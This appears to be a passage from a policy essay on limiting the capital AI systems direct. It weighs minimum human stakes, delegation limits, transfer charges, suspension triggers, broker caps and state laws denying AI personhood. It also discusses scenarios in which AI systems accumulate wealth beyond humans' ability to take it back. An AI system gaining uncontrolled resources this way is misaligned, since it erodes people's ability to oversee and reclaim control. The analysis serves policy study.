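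A minimum-stake rule would make things worse if it applied to the system itself. Giving the system a quarter of the portfolio would cut the wedge to 75 points, but the system would then own $25 million that no human owner could take back. A larger stake improves a human controller's incentives, but whether it would improve an AI system's depends on the system's goals.

A human fund manager who invests only clients' money has the same 100-point wedge between control and ownership as an AI system that does so. But the manager can lose her job or licence, or go to prison for fraud, and clients can usually move their money elsewhere. An AI system's owner can also withdraw the money if she still understands what the system is doing and can manage without it. The amount of capital that AI systems direct and how easily people can take it back are therefore better measures than the wedge.

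### Limiting the tiers of delegation

Israel counted listed companies, and the American utilities law counted holding companies. For AI, the closest equivalent would be counting steps of delegation, as when a person instructs an agent that instructs other agents. To enforce a limit of two steps, a regulator would need to know which agent acts for whom. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that the systems for identifying and registering agents do not yet exist. Some public registries let people declare that they own an agent's payment address, but Hodge reports that most don't. The companies that run the agents could probably enforce a limit best, since they can see when one agent starts another.

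Even a perfect register would not cap the capital that AI systems direct. Delegation among agents adds no money, whereas each tier of a pyramid brings in money from new outside investors. If an owner gives $100 million to one agent, which divides it among a thousand others, AI systems still direct $100 million.

One person could also easily avoid the limit by placing agents side by side under their own control, much as Eduardo Elsztain moved a company sideways to meet Israel's deadline. The limit's main benefit would be a shorter chain between each decision and a person who can answer for it.

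### A minimum stake for the human principal

A minimum-stake rule could apply instead to whoever puts an AI system in charge of other people's money. If the rule required them to own at least 20% of the fund, someone with $10 million could run a fund of at most $50 million, and Bridgewater would need $1 billion of its own money in a $5 billion strategy. Managers with that much at risk would have a strong reason to monitor the system.

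Securities regulators already license fund managers and could check who owns each fund. Proving that an AI system made the decisions would be much harder. A manager could avoid the rule by having an employee approve every trade without examining it, or could borrow the money for her stake.

The rule is too lax in some cases and too strict in others. It sets no limit on a billionaire who hands her own fortune to an AI system, because she owns all of it. But it would keep AI systems from managing most pension funds, since the money belongs to thousands of savers and no manager could own a fifth of it.

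### A charge at each step

A charge modelled on the American tax on dividends between companies could apply whenever one AI agent passes money to another. At 2% per transfer, five transfers would take 9.6% of the original sum, while a person who paid the final supplier directly would owe nothing.

Tax authorities would probably make payment companies collect the charge. That might be practical in x402, because 99.6% of the money moves in one digital currency, USDC. But the collector would have to know that an agent was paying, and Hodge explains that an agent and a scheduled script leave identical records. Operators could also keep all their agents inside one company and settle with outsiders once a month, much as American groups used consolidated returns.

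The charge on payments between agents would miss the largest pool of AI-directed capital, because when an AI system chooses shares for a fund, the fund pays the seller and no money passes between agents. The tax on AI-generated revenue that Kulveit and colleagues suggest could apply to such a fund, but someone would have to decide how much of the fund's revenue the AI system had generated.

An annual charge on AI-directed assets would avoid that calculation. At 1%, the charge on a $5 billion strategy would be $50 million a year, and owners would stop delegating wherever the system earned or saved them less than the charge. Owners would also have a reason to claim that people were making the decisions, so the authority would face the same problem of proof as with a minimum stake.

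### Suspending control on a trigger

A takeover bid triggers the EU's breakthrough rule. An AI system's authority could similarly lapse when a fund lost 10% in a week, when spending passed a set amount, or when enough owners voted for it. A regulator would only have to observe the loss, the spending or the vote. The bank or broker holding the assets could enforce the lapse by refusing the system's orders.

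An owner could avoid a spending trigger by spreading the money over many accounts, each below the limit. She could also restore the AI system's authority the next day, unless the law required a waiting period.

Suspension also requires people who can take over. Kulveit and colleagues expect financial markets could become too fast and complex for humans to take part in. Companies may also keep too few staff, since people familiar with Poesis's plans say it could manage billions of dollars with fewer than 100 employees. A suspension rule would therefore work best while AI systems still direct little capital.

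A trigger based on losses could also make a crisis worse. The Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, warns in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) that AI models with the same data and aims may act alike and amplify market stress. If one price fall suspended hundreds of these models at once, many buyers could disappear just when sellers needed them.

### Conditions of market access

Brokers and exchanges could refuse AI systems' orders, as the NYSE once refused to list companies with unequal voting rights, and some of the controls this would require already exist. US rules from 2011 require financial limits on orders before they reach the market, along with controlled access and monitoring, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026). The article recommends that the part of an AI system that chooses trades be unable to change those limits. A cap could be added to them,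 so that a broker would reject any order that took an owner's AI-directed assets above a set amount.

The broker would still have to know which orders came from an AI system. A regulator could presume that an AI system directs any account that trades faster than a person could review the orders. This presumption would work like the 10% test in the American utilities law, and an owner who disagreed would have to produce records of how people had made the decisions. The presumption would also cover ordinary trading programs, so lawmakers would need to exempt them or accept a broader cap on automated trading.

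Ordinary payment systems already keep many agents out. *Beyond the Sum* (2025) describes identity checks designed for humans, defences against bots at every stage, and card payments that take one to two days to settle. But x402 avoids most of this, because the agent signs the payment and another company submits it to the blockchain without any person approving it. Hodge adds that the payments are too small to trigger controls based on value.

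Access to computing power could also be made conditional on obeying a cap. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that every agent needs computing power to run. Data centre operators could cut off agents whose owners had broken a cap, but they can't see how much money an agent directs, so a financial regulator would have to tell them which agents to cut off.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) discusses a separate "sandbox" economy in which agents trade with one another. If that economy had a clear boundary, a regulator could limit the money crossing it without tracking every deal inside.

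The kind of competition that ended the NYSE's rule could also weaken any of these conditions. An AI system can move its orders to a foreign exchange much faster than a company can move its listing.

### Denying AI systems legal capacity

Several American states have declared by law that an AI system cannot be a legal person. Idaho enacted such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and in late June bills were pending in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, has challenged Utah's law in court. In September a Kentucky legislator announced a bill that would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to James's *Proposed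 Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

Some of the bills do more than deny AI systems personhood. Ohio's House Bill 469 would bar AI systems from serving as company directors or officers. A Missouri House bill would void any such appointment and bar AI systems from owning, controlling or holding title to property. A Missouri Senate bill contains the same bans on personhood and company office.

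These laws were not originally aimed at capital. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) recounts that the Idaho legislator who argued for the 2022 law warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on their software.

Rules that bar AI systems from owning property or sitting on boards are the easiest to enforce, because land and company registers show who the owners and directors are, and courts can refuse to recognise an AI system's claim. These rules also guarantee that some person or company can legally take the assets back.

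Laws that bar AI systems from owning property hardly limit the capital those systems direct, because a system doesn't need to own assets to direct them. A human director can sign whatever the system recommends, and a fund can make the trades it recommends while the investors keep the title. A court would probably not read Missouri's ban on AI systems "controlling" property as forbidding an owner to follow a system's instructions, because the ban concerns what the law recognises an AI system as capable of doing.

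Older law has much the same effect in states without such statutes. Under existing rules, an AI system cannot set up a corporation without legal persons to oversee its management, according to *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026). In financial markets, the AFM holds firms fully accountable for what their AI systems do, and it wants regulators to set clear accountability standards before firms deploy trading agents widely. Holding firms accountable doesn't limit how many decisions their AI systems may make.

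California has gone further for jobs with its No Robo Bosses Act, which forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or fire someone. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the result (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). The governor has signed the act (Hale, 2026, *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*).

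A similar law for investment would be meaningful only where decisions are slow. Poesis plans to hold 80 to 100 stocks for about three years each, so it would replace roughly 30 a year, few enough for people to examine each one. Someone who had to approve 500 trades in an eight-hour day would have less than a minute for each.

### Proposals for a cap, and the case against one

The closest published proposal to a cap on AI-directed capital is in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025), which suggests that governments set a maximum "agency level" for AI systems and forbid developers to exceed it, much as they set emission standards. This would limit how independently a system can act but not how much capital it directs, so a system with little independence could still choose investments for a trillion dollars of savings.

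Some scholars would give AI systems assets rather than withhold them. Corporations own property and pay fines without being conscious. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* argues that an agent with goals would need money or computing power to pursue them, so the threat of losing these could give it a reason to obey the law. *How to Count AIs* uses the same idea to propose a legal entity called an "A-corp", which would identify agents and hold them liable through the resources they need.

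That could help with AI systems that break the law. It would not address the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, which needs no lawbreaking, and it would let AI systems accumulate the wealth that a cap is meant to limit. The Regulatory Review objects more modestly that none of the state laws has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review. A ten-year limit would let legislators reconsider as the evidence changes.

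The more direct objection to a cap is that investors would lose returns. They would have lost little so far, since ESMA found that funds using AI performed neither significantly better nor worse than others, but the systems those funds used are now badly out of date. If AI systems earned two percentage points a year more than human managers, a cap that kept them from directing $1 trillion would cost investors $20 billion a year.

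Kulveit and colleagues accept that limits on AI influence would sacrifice value, and that the more value they sacrificed, the stronger the incentive to evade them would be. A cap is therefore easiest to pass while it restricts almost nobody. Legislators who acted early would also have few existing arrangements to exempt. When Korea banned new ownership loops, it exempted hundreds of existing ones.

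Capital could also move to countries without a cap. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the strongest economies would then be those where people had given up the most control. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps unless countries coordinate. Even within the EU, almost no member state adopted the optional breakthrough rule.
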